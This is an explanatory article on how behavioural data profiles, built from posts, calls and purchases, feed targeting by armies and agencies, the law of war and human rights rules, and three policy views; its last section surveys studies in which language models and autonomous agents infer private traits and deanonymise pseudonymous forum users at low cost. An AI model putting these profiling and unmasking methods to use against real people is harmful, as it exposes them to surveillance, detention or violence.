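# Behavioural data profiles and the targeting of people by autonomous systems

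## What a data profile is and how it can lead to force

A behavioural data profile is a record of one person's or device's actions, such as posts, likes, calls, movements and purchases, together with the traits inferred from them. Advertisers use such profiles to decide who sees which advertisement. Police forces, border agencies, intelligence services and armies use them too, and some have relied on them to help decide whom to detain, deport or kill. Artificial intelligence (AI) can infer traits from more data than any staff of analysts could read, and it can guide weapons that strike without a person choosing the target. These are mostly separate technologies, though public debate often treats them as one machine that reads people's posts and then hunts down the people who wrote them. Several steps lie between a post and an act of force, and each can go wrong in its own way.

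Data for building profiles is plentiful. *Digital Targeting* (King, 2024), a study of how armed forces use AI in practice, cites an estimate that the world creates 18 million gigabytes of new data every minute. Text messages, internet orders and photographs each add a little to this total.

### From records to a selector

Mara, a fictional character, is a 34-year-old pharmacist in a country whose army is fighting an armed movement in the province where she grew up. She phones an aunt there most evenings, follows two local news channels that the movement's supporters also follow, gives to a flood relief fund, and drives to the province every second month. Her phone company, social network, bank and map app each record some of this. Much of what they record is metadata, which is data about a communication (who, when and where) without its content. The state can obtain such records by court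 order or interception, or buy them from data brokers, companies that collect, infer and sell data about people with whom they have no direct relationship.

Once an agency has joined the records under one name or number, it can use them to predict traits that a person has not disclosed, such as political views. This is called attribute inference. Developers usually start with people whose trait they already know, use a model to find which recorded actions are more common among them, and apply the model to everyone else. Mara might score 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1 for "supports the movement". This means that her records resemble those of known supporters, although nobody has observed her saying or doing anything on the movement's behalf.

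In *Defending the Boundary*, a legal study for the Geneva Academy, a centre for the law of war and human rights, Brehm (2017) broadly describes profiling as an agency sorting people by what it can observe in order to infer what it cannot. Those profiled usually do not know it. Brehm quotes a warning from a paper for a Council of Europe committee on data protection that forecasts made about people in this way rest on "the previous behaviour of other individuals whom they do not know".

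A score has no effect until someone uses it as a selector, an identifier or criterion that picks people out of a larger set. A phone number can be a selector, and so can a score above a threshold, as when the US National Security Agency scored mobile phone users in Pakistan under a programme called SKYNET. If the agency in Mara's country sets its threshold at 0.85, she is on the list. Raising it to 0.90 would take her off, though nothing about her would have changed.

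Whoever sets that threshold also decides, knowingly or not, roughly how many people will be wrongly listed. Brehm draws a moral contrast between a commander who orders shelling with unguided artillery and must reckon with its inaccuracy, and a designer who accepts in advance that a percentage of people will be wrongly selected so that an automated system can work. The contrast is less sharp than Brehm suggests, because a commander who relies on paid informers also knows beforehand that some of them will name the wrong man. But a threshold also gives people a way to adjust the length of the list. They can raise the threshold when the list grows too long, or lower it when superiors want more names.

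### From a profile to a body

Mara's place on the list cannot hurt her until someone connects the record to her, to a device she carries, or to a place where she will be. The score belongs only to an account, a number or a device. In peacetime, making this connection is often easy, since a state that issues passports already has its citizens' photographs and addresses. In a war zone, where families are displaced and phones change hands, it can be the least reliable step in the process.

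The link between a profile and a person can fail even when the inference is sound. Mara's phone contract may be in her husband's name, or her teenage son may be the one who follows the news channels on the family tablet. If nine in ten people on a list have the trait, nine in ten links lead to the right person, and the errors are independent, then both steps succeed in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of cases. In nearly one case in five, at least one step has failed before anybody considers whether the trait was a reason to act.

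No weapon can sense a political opinion, so an online profile must be linked to something a weapon can sense. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists what autonomous weapons measure: heat, light, movement, shape, velocity, weight, and acoustic or electromagnetic signals. A camera with suitable software can match a face to a stored image, and a receiver can recognise a phone by its signal, but only if someone has already put that face or phone on a list. An online profile can reach the weapon only through that list.

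Sensors can detect marks that people take as signs of allegiance, such as a uniform or a flag. Selecting targets by those marks would rest on a crude guess about a group and would require no online data.

### Three arrangements that debate runs together

What becomes of Mara depends on who holds the list and how they act on it.

In what armies call decision support, software proposes or ranks targets and a person decides. An intelligence program might send an officer Mara's name with two hundred others, and the officer may study her file for an hour or approve her as a target in seconds. The weapon can be ordinary, such as a shell or a missile that a pilot releases. The behavioural profile largely determines whom the software proposes, as it reportedly did in Lavender, an Israeli military system that rated residents of Gaza for likely membership in armed groups. The ICRC's definition of an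 autonomous weapon excludes decision-support software, so much of the argument about "killer robots" leaves it out.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It attacks when it detects a target profile, which is a pattern of sensor data such as the radar signature of a type of warship. Despite the similar name, a target profile has little in common with a behavioural data profile. Autonomous weapons need not be sophisticated or even electronic. The ICRC counts landmines among them, along with ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles and certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons policy, argues in *Target profiles* (2019) that such a weapon attacks the source of a data pattern and not a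 thing as humans would understand it.

An autonomous weapon of this kind therefore does not use Mara's posts and phone calls, but her truck might trigger it. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, which similar trucks full of fleeing civilians could easily trigger. Whoever activated the weapon would probably not know whose truck it would hit, and this ignorance is central to the ICRC's objection. Decision support endangers Mara because of what is in her file, even if it is wrong, whereas this weapon could hit her truck without anyone having considered her at all.

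Agencies can also use a score for coercive targeting, which means choosing people for detention, deportation, interrogation or similar measures short of killing. No weapon needs to find Mara, because she presents herself at an airport desk or a visa office. Brehm's examples long predate current AI. Russian authorities kept a "Surveillance Database" of potential extremists, and police subjected a human rights activist to law enforcement measures because his name was in it. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in his case, *Shimovolos v Russia*, and held that membership of a human rights organisation was not enough to justify an arrest.

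After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German police went further and searched large sets of personal data for terrorist "sleepers", using criteria such as age, sex, faith, nationality, country of birth and university enrolment. The search covered between 200,000 and 300,000 people. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 2006 that such a search required a concrete danger to national security or to someone's life, limb or freedom, and that a general terrorist threat was not enough. Brehm also mentions the American no-fly list, which draws on predictive assessments of people. A federal court in Oregon struck down the list's appeal procedure in 2014.

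An army could merge the arrangements by loading the faces or phone identifiers from a software-made list into a weapon that then searched for them, and the two meanings of "profile" would become the same. Brehm takes this possibility seriously and imagines a weapon with access to surveillance data held anywhere in the world. The military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher had already suggested that armies might program autonomous weapons partly from "pattern of life analysis", the study of how people in an area habitually move and behave.

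### What is on the public record

King argues that armed forces have so far used AI mainly to process data and so find targets faster, and that scholars have paid too much attention to autonomous drone swarms. One of his two cases is the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which in 2022 used AI-processed data to help Ukraine identify Russian targets, many of which Ukrainian artillery and rockets then struck. The other is a mass COVID testing campaign in Liverpool, where the target was a virus. His evidence predates the newest systems, but the ICRC's 2026 paper is consistent with his argument, as it lists the rapid integration of AI into targeting among current military trends.

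The ICRC reports that armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians and under human supervision. Some recent reports describe possible exceptions. *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (Axios, 2021) relays a United Nations panel's finding that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone may have hunted down and engaged retreating soldiers in Libya in 2020. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a test near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024 in which Ukrainian drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers with no human oversight, though the journal qualifies its account with "if confirmed".

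The best-documented case is from July 2026, when a Russian drone killed three people in Ukraine. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. According to *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026), the drone headed for propane tanks at a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July, hit a wall before reaching them, and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties. The drone was targeting the tanks, and the victims' identities played no part in the targeting.

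None of these accounts describes a weapon that chose a person by an online profile, and the ICRC's survey of current practice contains no such case. This does not prove that it has never happened, since armies do not publish how they program their weapons, and most public knowledge of the intelligence programmes comes from leaks and unnamed insiders. In the documented cases, behavioural profiles were used to produce lists that people then acted on.

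Much of the popular picture of this kind of targeting comes from *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film that the computer scientist Stuart Russell made with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology. In the film, tiny drones with face recognition and a small explosive charge kill politicians, and then student activists whom the attackers have picked out through social media. According to Jones (2021), some critics called the scenario unrealistic.

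In the film, the whole chain runs through one device and every step succeeds. The inference is right, the profile is linked to a face, and the drone finds the student it is targeting. Each component exists in some form, and the 2026 reports make the drone's part look much less fanciful than it did in 2017. The use of all the components together remains undocumented.

### Which law applies

Two bodies of law govern force against people. One, the law of war, or international humanitarian law, applies only in armed conflict. It lets the parties attack enemy combatants and military objectives but forbids them to attack civilians, except while those civilians take a direct part in hostilities. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Mara sells medicines and phones her aunt. Even if the software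 has guessed her sympathies correctly, holding them is not taking a direct part in hostilities, so an attack on her would be unlawful.

Human rights law applies in both peace and war. Away from the fighting, it governs the use of force, and its rules are much stricter than those for combat. According to Brehm, who notes some debate about the standard, lethal force is allowed only as a last resort against an imminent or grave threat of death or serious injury. A soldier may in principle fire on someone because they are an enemy combatant, but police must also consider the conduct of the individual in front of them. Resemblance to a dangerous category is therefore not grounds for arresting or shooting anyone.

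An armed conflict does not suspend the stricter rules everywhere in a country. Brehm argues that when soldiers stop Mara at a checkpoint and hold her because of her score, law enforcement standards still apply, because the detention is an exercise of state authority and not part of the fighting. States and lawyers disagree about which body of law covers strikes like a missile fired at her car in the capital, hundreds of kilometres from the front, and about how far a state's human rights duties extend when it kills someone abroad.

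## Three views on using profiles to select people

The law of war determines whom a soldier may attack, but it contains few rules about what evidence a commander may use to decide that someone is in that group. The evidence could be an informer's tip, an intercepted call, a rifle seen through binoculars or a score like Mara's. Writers disagree about whether such a score should count as evidence of this kind, and their positions fall roughly into three views.

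On the intelligence-aid view, a profile is one legitimate source of intelligence, provided a person decides. On the prohibition view, nobody should use force against a person because of a profile. Supporters of the source-control view would impose restrictions earlier, on the data and models that agencies use to make profiles. Few of the people described here use these labels for themselves, and some organisations combine parts of two views.

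### A profile as one source among several

American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan had to distinguish members of enemy groups from everyone else, though those members rarely wore uniforms and some fought only now and then. US forces detained at least 150,000 people in the two wars, according to Ashley Deeks's *Predicting Enemies* (2018), a law journal article on how the US military might use algorithms to choose whom to detain and whom to attack.

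Supporters of the intelligence-aid view argue that, since somebody must judge, the fair comparison is between judging with a profile and judging without one. Judgement without a profile also goes wrong, because informers lie to settle debts and tired officers see what they expect to see. Deeks thinks a carefully tested algorithm could take in more of what a government already knows and be less prone to human bias.

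The best evidence Deeks offers comes from American courts, where judges decide millions of times a year whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on more than 500,000 people arrested in New York City and tested it on 200,000 others. Their results suggest that judges who followed such a program could cut crime by about a fifth without detaining more people, because they would detain different ones. An army might similarly hope to raid the wrong house less often while carrying out the same number of raids.

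Deeks doubts that the result would carry over easily. The New York researchers knew each defendant's age, charge and criminal record, and could find out whether police had arrested the defendant again. An army in a foreign country has little of this information, and what it has is often skewed. A US team that tried to use data against roadside bombs in Iraq learned more from bombs that had failed than from those that had gone off, so it knew most about the least effective bombs.

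Deeks would have officials treat a prediction as one item in a wider analysis, and weigh it by how often the program has been right before and whether it agrees with what they know from other sources. Military doctrine could tell them that they may ignore a prediction whose basis they cannot explain, and they should never decide on a recommendation alone. Suppose an officer opens Mara's file and finds a score of 0.87, but no informer has heard of her and her intercepted calls are only about her aunt's health. On Deeks's view, the officer should give the score very little weight. The software may still have been useful if it also brought up the file of a man who buys detonators.

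The bluntest defence of the practice is *Eyes Wide Shut* (2014), by the American military law scholars Jenks and Corn. It responds to a report by the journalists Jeremy Scahill and Glenn Greenwald that the National Security Agency found drone targets for the military by tracking mobile phones. Jenks and Corn saw nothing new in this, since armies have long relied on intercepted signals and soldiers seldom see the people they fire at. When insurgents fire mortars at an outpost, radar locates the launch point, and gunners or aircraft attack whoever is there. Against an enemy with few radars of its own, the signals that matter come from phones. Jenks and Corn add that commanders take far more care with phone-based strikes than with return fire, since a drone strike could require 18 months or more of intelligence work and US policy demanded at least two sources.

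The comparison is imperfect because a shell's path shows that someone has just fired a mortar, while a pattern of calls shows whom a person talks to.

Jenks and Corn judge errors by the legal standard, which requires a commander to make a good-faith effort to gather accurate information and to take feasible precautions. They argue that a reasonable decision can still be wrong. If a Taliban commander gives his phone to a relative to mislead his pursuers and a missile kills the relative, they hold the Taliban commander responsible. Their argument is persuasive when the handover is a trick, but much less so when a family simply shares a phone. An army that knows how common phone sharing is cannot blame the resulting deaths on bad luck.

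Deeks also wants the military to explain publicly what law it applies, how it tests its data and how it trains officers not to trust the software too readily. It could still keep particular predictions and operations secret. Machine-learning programs are often hard to explain even to their users, and armies are secretive, a combination Deeks calls a "double black box". The United States lost its allies' cooperation and damaged its reputation by using secret prisons and harsh interrogations after 2001, and Deeks sees a similar risk in secret algorithms.

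### No force on the strength of a profile

Opponents object that Mara's score is the wrong kind of evidence because it is based on what other people with similar records turned out to be. An informer who reports that Mara hid a rifle may be lying, but the accusation is about something she did. Human Rights Watch argues in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks in Geneva, that the law requires a commander to judge each case in its context, and that statistical inference cannot replace that judgement. It fears that commanders will come to accept probabilities instead, and that the protection of civilians will weaken without anyone openly deciding to lower it.

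Deeks, who does not oppose such software, gives a good example of the danger. American police have used a program called Beware, which rates people and addresses red, yellow or green according to the threat they supposedly pose. A pastor who befriended a group of troubled young men could be rated red just for spending time with them. More data of the same kind would make the problem worse, because each visit would strengthen his link to the group.

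A profile also describes a person's past behaviour. The ICRC warns that a person's status and legal protection can change rapidly before a strike. Its warning is about autonomous weapons, but it applies equally to a list of names, because a fighter who surrendered ten minutes ago has the same call history as before.

Another objection is that Mara cannot dispute or avoid a pattern she has never heard of. If the army published its criteria, she could stop phoning her aunt, but fighters would change their habits too and the criteria would stop working. Agencies that select people by pattern therefore have a lasting reason to keep the pattern secret.

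Deeks concedes much of this. People affected by an algorithm may not know it exists, and those who find out face barriers of language and expertise. In Fresno, California, the company behind Beware refused to tell the city council, or the police officers who used the program, how it decided which people to rate red. In wars between a state and an armed group, international law does not oblige states to set up any forum where detainees can challenge their detention, and people killed in a strike have no chance to challenge the decision to target them.

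Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups that Human Rights Watch helped to found, calls the wider process digital dehumanisation, which it defines as reducing people to data and then using the data to make decisions or take actions that harm them. Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* (2023) describes this as a central theme when campaigners from 29 countries met in Costa Rica in 2023. The term covers civilian life as well as war, so a visa refusal and a missile fired at Mara's car could both be examples.

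Part of the argument is about dignity. Stop Killer Robots writes that killer robots would not see people, because people "would be processed". The coalition's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2025) adds that automated killing endangers the presumption of innocence and erases the circumstances of the person targeted. On this reasoning, even a perfectly accurate system would wrong the people it selected.

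The campaign also predicts that people find it easier to harm others who appear to them as data points. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, notes that this warning echoes a body of research. This is plausible, but soldiers dehumanised their enemies long before databases existed, and an analyst who has followed a man's calls for 18 months may know him far better than a bomber crew knows the people below. The prediction seems most likely to hold where an officer must review hundreds of names with only moments for each.

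Armies value AI partly for its speed, and the law requires only the precautions that are feasible in the circumstances. Human Rights Watch argues that if a commander adopts a system that leaves no time to check targets, the shortage of time cannot then excuse the failure to check them.

Holders of this view want different things in practice. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots call for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, until states meet conditions such as meaningful human control. The moratorium would not cover a profile that analysts compiled by hand. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more permissive about software. It accepts programs that inform a commander's judgement without replacing it, and suggests that some could protect civilians by tracking where they are.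 But the ICRC also warns that military AI often increases the risks to civilians. It would ban autonomous weapons aimed at people, though one of its officials stressed in a report by Al-Monitor (2026) that it would not ban all autonomous weapons.

Human Rights Watch and Deeks disagree less than their conclusions suggest, and much of their disagreement is over the word "basis". Deeks would forbid a decision that rests entirely on a prediction, while Human Rights Watch would forbid making the prediction its basis. An officer who opens Mara's file because of her score, finds one ambiguous phone call and approves a strike might satisfy Deeks's rule and break Human Rights Watch's.

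### Stopping the profile before it exists

In all these examples, the officer already has a file on the person. People who hold the source-control view ask why anyone has such a file on a pharmacist.

Much of a profile's contents may be for sale. *Iran War Shows Adversaries Can Exploit Big Data, Too* (Sherman, 2026) describes thousands of data brokers that trade in people's religion, sexual orientation, debts, prescriptions and live phone locations. Some sell thousands of details about a single person, often with very poor checks on the buyer. The buyer may not need to infer any attributes, because the broker has already done so. Most of the profile exists before an army considers which weapon to use, and a ban on one use of the profile leaves the others open.

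Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has explained why existing privacy law may not help. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* quotes a statement he made during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use the company's models. He wrote that current US law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless, he wrote, but powerful AI can combine them "into a comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically and at huge scale. He concluded that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up.

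Mara's bank, map app and phone company each hold a few of her records, and none of them holds anything that looks like support for an armed movement. A law that protects records according to how sensitive each one is would protect little here, because the damaging inference appears only when someone combines the records.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, told Axios that the department already has sufficient policy on AI and autonomous weapons. That may be true of weapons, but it does not address Amodei's point about what the government may buy, and Pentagon policy does not bind other countries' armies.

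A central point in Sherman's case is that adversaries can buy the same commercial data that American officials tend to see as an advantage for their own side. US Central Command has received reports of an adversary using commercial location data against American personnel. Sherman argues that the gaps legislators left in privacy law for the sake of national security can become threats to it. Rules written with hobbyists and petty criminals in mind would not help much, because the buyers who can do the most harm are states. They have the money to acquire the data, the computing power to process them and analysts who can interpret them.

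An early barrier would also protect people from more than weapons. A rule that stopped Mara's bank or map app from passing on her records would help her both on the road and at an airport desk, where a weapons treaty would do nothing for her. The source-control and prohibition views overlap here. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* describes a "pipeline of harm" that begins when someone collects personal data without informed consent and ends with autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch likewise wants states to keep data out of targeting systems if it was gathered in breach of human rights or repurposed beyond a stated and legitimate aim.

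Limits on using profiles to select people can apply to the software as well as the data. Deeks cites reporting that the US government may have asked companies such as Facebook whether they would give their own users "radicalism scores". A company that refuses such a request prevents its own model from being used this way, but the posts remain, and an agency with enough skill could score them itself.

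The view is weakest against a person's own government. Mara's state can order her phone company to hand over its records, and closing the brokers would not change that. Better privacy law could limit how long companies keep records, but a government that wants them can write the law to suit itself. Source control protects people better from foreign armies, which often have to buy or steal what the local state can demand, but it still needs many countries to act. Sherman observes that many, including some in Europe, have failed to regulate brokers strongly.

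Rules that made open online sources unavailable could also harm civilians. The ICRC has recommended that armies fighting in cities consult such sources to learn where civilians are, and without them commanders could know less about the people around a target.

People who want the data closed have different reasons. Sherman is mainly concerned with the safety of American forces and the secrecy of their operations, while Human Rights Watch is concerned with people like Mara. A government could share Sherman's concern and still want to keep buying data about foreigners. But it would have difficulty protecting its own forces and operations while doing so, because a broker that sells to its agencies may also sell to a front company that works for its enemies.

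### What all three accept

Nobody in this debate defends attacking people for their ethnicity, faith or opinions. Deeks, Jenks and Corn, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch all start from the principle of distinction, the law's ban on attacking civilians. That ban already rules out a strike on Mara for her sympathies.

The agreement covers reasons for an attack but is less firm on what may go into a score. Even if an analyst never enters ethnicity into a program, the language of someone's calls and the town where they grew up can carry much the same information. Deeks shows how this happens with arrests in American cities. If police arrest black men more often than others for the same conduct, a program that learns from arrest records will rate black men as more likely to reoffend, even when that is false. A programmer might also treat owning a gun as a sign of danger, although a great many men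 in Afghanistan and Yemen carry one. The ICRC lists age, gender, ethnicity and disability among the biases that such systems can amplify. Someone who sincerely rejects ethnic targeting could therefore approve a list largely shaped by ethnicity.

Most of these writers also agree that a person must decide. The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric (2026), raised human control at the UN Security Council in November. Jenks and Corn rely on the judgement of a reasonable commander, and Deeks assumes that officers make the final choice. Deeks, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch all say this safeguard is weakened by automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other information should raise doubts. Deeks expects the bias to be at least as strong in soldiers as in judges, because soldiers work under more time pressure and are probably more comfortable with technology.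 Deeks hopes training and doctrine will help considerably, while Human Rights Watch wants armies to stop using AI as the basis for targeting until better safeguards exist.

Deeks and Human Rights Watch both want more openness, but they mean different things by it. Deeks wants the military to publish its standards, and accepts that outsiders may be unable to check whether it trained a program on biased data. In Human Rights Watch's view, that would leave victims without a proper route to redress, because a family cannot show that a system made a mistake if nobody outside the army may examine it.

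### Where they part

Some of the remaining disagreement among the three views depends on facts. One is how much online behaviour reveals about a person. If it reveals little, that would undermine the case for using profiles at all, but if it reveals a lot, the trade in data would be more dangerous because every buyer could draw the same inferences. Another is how many of the people a profile flags are flagged wrongly, and a model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to that. The prohibition view depends least on these facts, because its holders object to selecting people by resemblance even when the resemblance is real.

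Whether a pattern of behaviour can make someone a lawful target depends on both the law and the facts. Jenks and Corn think that signals and patterns can justify an attack if the commander's belief is reasonable. Human Rights Watch replies that a belief cannot be reasonable if the commander cannot test what the software reports.

Deeks's position also depends on officers overruling the software when they should. The most detailed evidence on whether they do comes from the war in Gaza, although the Israeli military disputes journalists' accounts of how it used its tools. Detention and deportation test the views differently, because an agency can release someone it detained by mistake. That possibility strengthens the case for using imperfect predictions, but it may also make officials less careful with them.

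The other disagreements are about which barriers would work. Source control requires a way to stop people from buying personal data to target others, even when they lie about who they are. The treaty on autonomous weapons that the ICRC wants might not cover a list of names that software draws up and soldiers act on. AI companies can refuse certain uses of their models, as Anthropic did when it ruled out mass domestic surveillance, but one company's refusal may achieve little if a government can turn to another company.

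## How much does online behaviour reveal about a person?

A Facebook Like is a single click that marks approval of something such as a band, a shop or a television programme. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) tested how well a person's Likes could predict traits that people might prefer to keep private. Their subjects were 58,466 American volunteers who had installed the Facebook app myPersonality and shared their profiles. Facebook made Likes public by default at the time.

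The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 things people had liked. They compressed it to 100 columns, each capturing Likes that tended to go together, and fitted a standard statistical model to predict traits from those 100 numbers. To test the model, they split the volunteers into ten groups and predicted each group's traits with a model fitted to the other nine.

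The model scored 95% at telling African Americans from white Americans, 85% for Democrats and Republicans, 88% for gay and straight men, and 75% for gay and straight women. Few of these predictions depended on obvious clues. Fewer than 5% of the users whom the researchers classed as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on likes for popular things such as Britney Spears, each of which added only a little information.

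### What a score of 88% means

These percentages are values of the AUC, or "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the trait than to a randomly chosen person without it. A model that ranks people perfectly has an AUC of 100%, and one that ranks them at random has 50%.

The result for gay men means that if someone picked one gay man and one straight man at random, the model would rank the gay man higher 88 times in 100. It does not mean that the model was right about 88 men in every 100. An agency never starts with one person from each group. It has a long list of people, most of whom lack the trait.

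A useless model can also have a high share of correct guesses. In this sample, 4.3% of the men counted as gay, so a program that called every man straight would be right 95.7% of the time, but its AUC would be 50%. Even with a good AUC, the share of people above a threshold who are there by mistake depends on how rare the trait is.

How the researchers established the true answers matters as much as the model's score. They judged ethnicity from profile photographs and took sexual orientation from the Facebook field in which users stated whether they were interested in men or women. A gay man who hid his orientation and entered "women" counted as straight. The model therefore learned to recognise men who were open about being gay, while the men for whom exposure would be most dangerous were either missing from the data or mislabelled.

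Kosinski and colleagues' model was less accurate at predicting relationship status and whether people smoked, drank or took drugs, with AUCs between 65% and 73%. Part of the gap may come from smaller samples, since only about a thousand people answered the questions about these habits. The pattern is still a problem for anyone who would choose targets this way, because the model was best at predicting ethnicity, which nobody in this debate accepts as a reason for an attack, and much weaker at predicting what people did.

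### What language models changed

The 2013 method needed data on many people whose traits the researchers already knew, and it worked only on the kind of record they had fitted it to, so a model built on Likes could not be used on forum posts. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, removed both limits. They have already learned from vast amounts of text how places, jobs, opinions and turns of phrase go together, so anyone can give such a model a person's comments and ask what they suggest about the writer.

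In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues made the first thorough study of how well language models infer personal attributes from text. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 profiles on Reddit, a discussion site where most people use pseudonyms, and tested nine models on eight attributes, including age, sex, location, occupation and income. In one example, a writer complains about an intersection where they always get stuck waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, recognised this as a traffic manoeuvre particular to Melbourne and placed the writer there.

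GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the attributes, with accuracy ranging from 98% for sex to 63% for income. Staab and colleagues estimate that it cost about a hundredth as much as human readers would and took 1/240 of the time.

The 85.5% figure measures how often the model agreed with careful human readers when those readers could tell the answer, not the share of facts about people that their posts reveal. The researchers had no outside record of who these people were, so they read each profile themselves and wrote down what they could infer, sometimes with the help of a search engine. They kept the 1,066 answers of which they were reasonably sure, out of a possible 4,160 (eight attributes for 520 people), so about three-quarters of the possible answers were not scored. None of the eight attributes was political allegiance, ethnicity or sexuality.

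### Politics without political talk

In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could infer people's political party from what they wrote online. They studied two groups of Americans: 3,511 people who had stated their party on Debate.org, a debating site, and about 2,000 Reddit users active in either a conservative or a Democratic forum. They excluded anything the Reddit users had written in those two forums. For each text, the model judged whether the writer was a Republican or a Democrat and gave its level of confidence.

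The study measured success with the F1 score, which falls both when a model misses people and when it flags the wrong ones. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on this task. Using only texts on subjects other than politics, and counting only the model's most confident answers for each person, GPT-4o scored 0.80 on Reddit and 0.69 on Debate.org. On single non-political texts from Reddit it scored only 0.61, so any one text revealed little and most of the accuracy came from combining many.

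"Other than politics" was broadly defined. It included religion, economics and health, where words such as "abortion" and "minimum wage" went with the model's most confident answers. Sport, music, fashion and films revealed less, though mentions of Tesla or Taylor Swift helped. Lee and colleagues anticipated the objection that some of these texts were political, and used separate software to remove any that might be openly so. They report that accuracy remained strong.

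Another limit is harder to remove. Everyone in the test had shown an attachment to one of two parties, and the model had to pick one of them, so it could not identify someone who supported neither. If Mara's government used software like this to find out whether she supported the movement or the army, the software would pick one even if she was sick of both.

Later systems need even less guidance. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoProfiler, in which four language-model agents plan, collect, infer and check without human help. Earlier researchers told their models which attributes to look for, whereas AutoProfiler records whatever personal details it finds, including health conditions and relationships. The researchers ran it on 250 Reddit users with an average of 857 posts and comments each, and estimated that it was more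 than 120 times as fast as human profilers, at less than a fiftieth of the cost.

Two of the researchers then checked 1,000 of the system's inferences by hand and agreed with all those it had rated above 3 on its five-point confidence scale. This check measures agreement between readers of the same posts, as in the earlier Reddit study. To compare inferences with public facts, the researchers used 220 Twitter accounts belonging to verified figures and people with public profiles, who had little reason to hide their identities.

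### What a person is shown

A user who stops posting still sees advertisements. Platforms choose these partly from what they know about the user, so anyone who can see the adverts might learn some of it too. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Ads Become Profiles* with 891 Australian volunteers, who installed a browser plugin that recorded the adverts on their Facebook feeds and filled in a questionnaire about themselves. The data covered more than 435,000 advert views between 2021 and 2023.

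Given people's full advert histories, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model correctly identified sex for 76% of them and the exact age bracket for about 41%, with an average age error of less than one bracket. It chose the correct party preference from five options for 41.6% of people. Chen and colleagues compare this with 20% for random guessing and about 20% for guesses based on national voting patterns.

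According to the study's table of participants, 37.2% supported the Labor party, so a program that ignored the adverts and always answered "Labor" would have been right for 37.2% of them. Using the adverts improved accuracy by little more than four percentage points. The comparison with national voting was misleading because the volunteers' political views were so unlike the nation's. Only 28 of the 891 supported the conservative coalition, while 315 supported the Greens.

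Better models may not be better at inferring a person's politics from the adverts they see. On a sample of 100 browsing sessions, GPT-5 identified the person's sex correctly in 76% of cases, against 60% for the older GPT-4o, but it identified their party in only 25%, against 26% for GPT-4o. Six human judges also averaged 25% on party. The sample is small, but the most likely explanation is that a short run of adverts contains very little information about how someone votes.

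### From an account to a name

A trait inferred from a pseudonymous account is of limited use to an agency that does not know whose account it is. Deanonymisation means linking such an account to a real person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an accuracy of 85% to 92% for AutoProfiler's inferences, then tests deanonymisation.

Researchers tested whether a language model with web access could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, from summaries of their activity. They chose users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, because it would have been unethical to unmask people who wanted to stay hidden, and there would have been no way to check the answers. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the summaries before giving them to the model. It correctly identified 226 users (67%), named the wrong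 person for 25, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

In a larger experiment, the system searched for the accounts of 987 known people among about 89,000 active users of the forum. When it was set to be cautious enough that 99% of its guesses were right, it found 45% of the accounts. An older technique that matched structured details such as employers and cities found 0.1% at the same accuracy.

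People are much easier to identify when they write more. In another test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match people across different film forums on Reddit, using only their comments about films. When nine in ten of its guesses were right, the system found 3% of those who had mentioned a single film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

These results probably overstate how well the method works, as the researchers acknowledge, because people who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. They argue that this inflates the share of people found but should not make wrong guesses any rarer. They also tested the method in a more realistic case, using interview transcripts that Anthropic had redacted before publication to protect the scientists interviewed. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the system seemed to identify nine correctly and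 two wrongly, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

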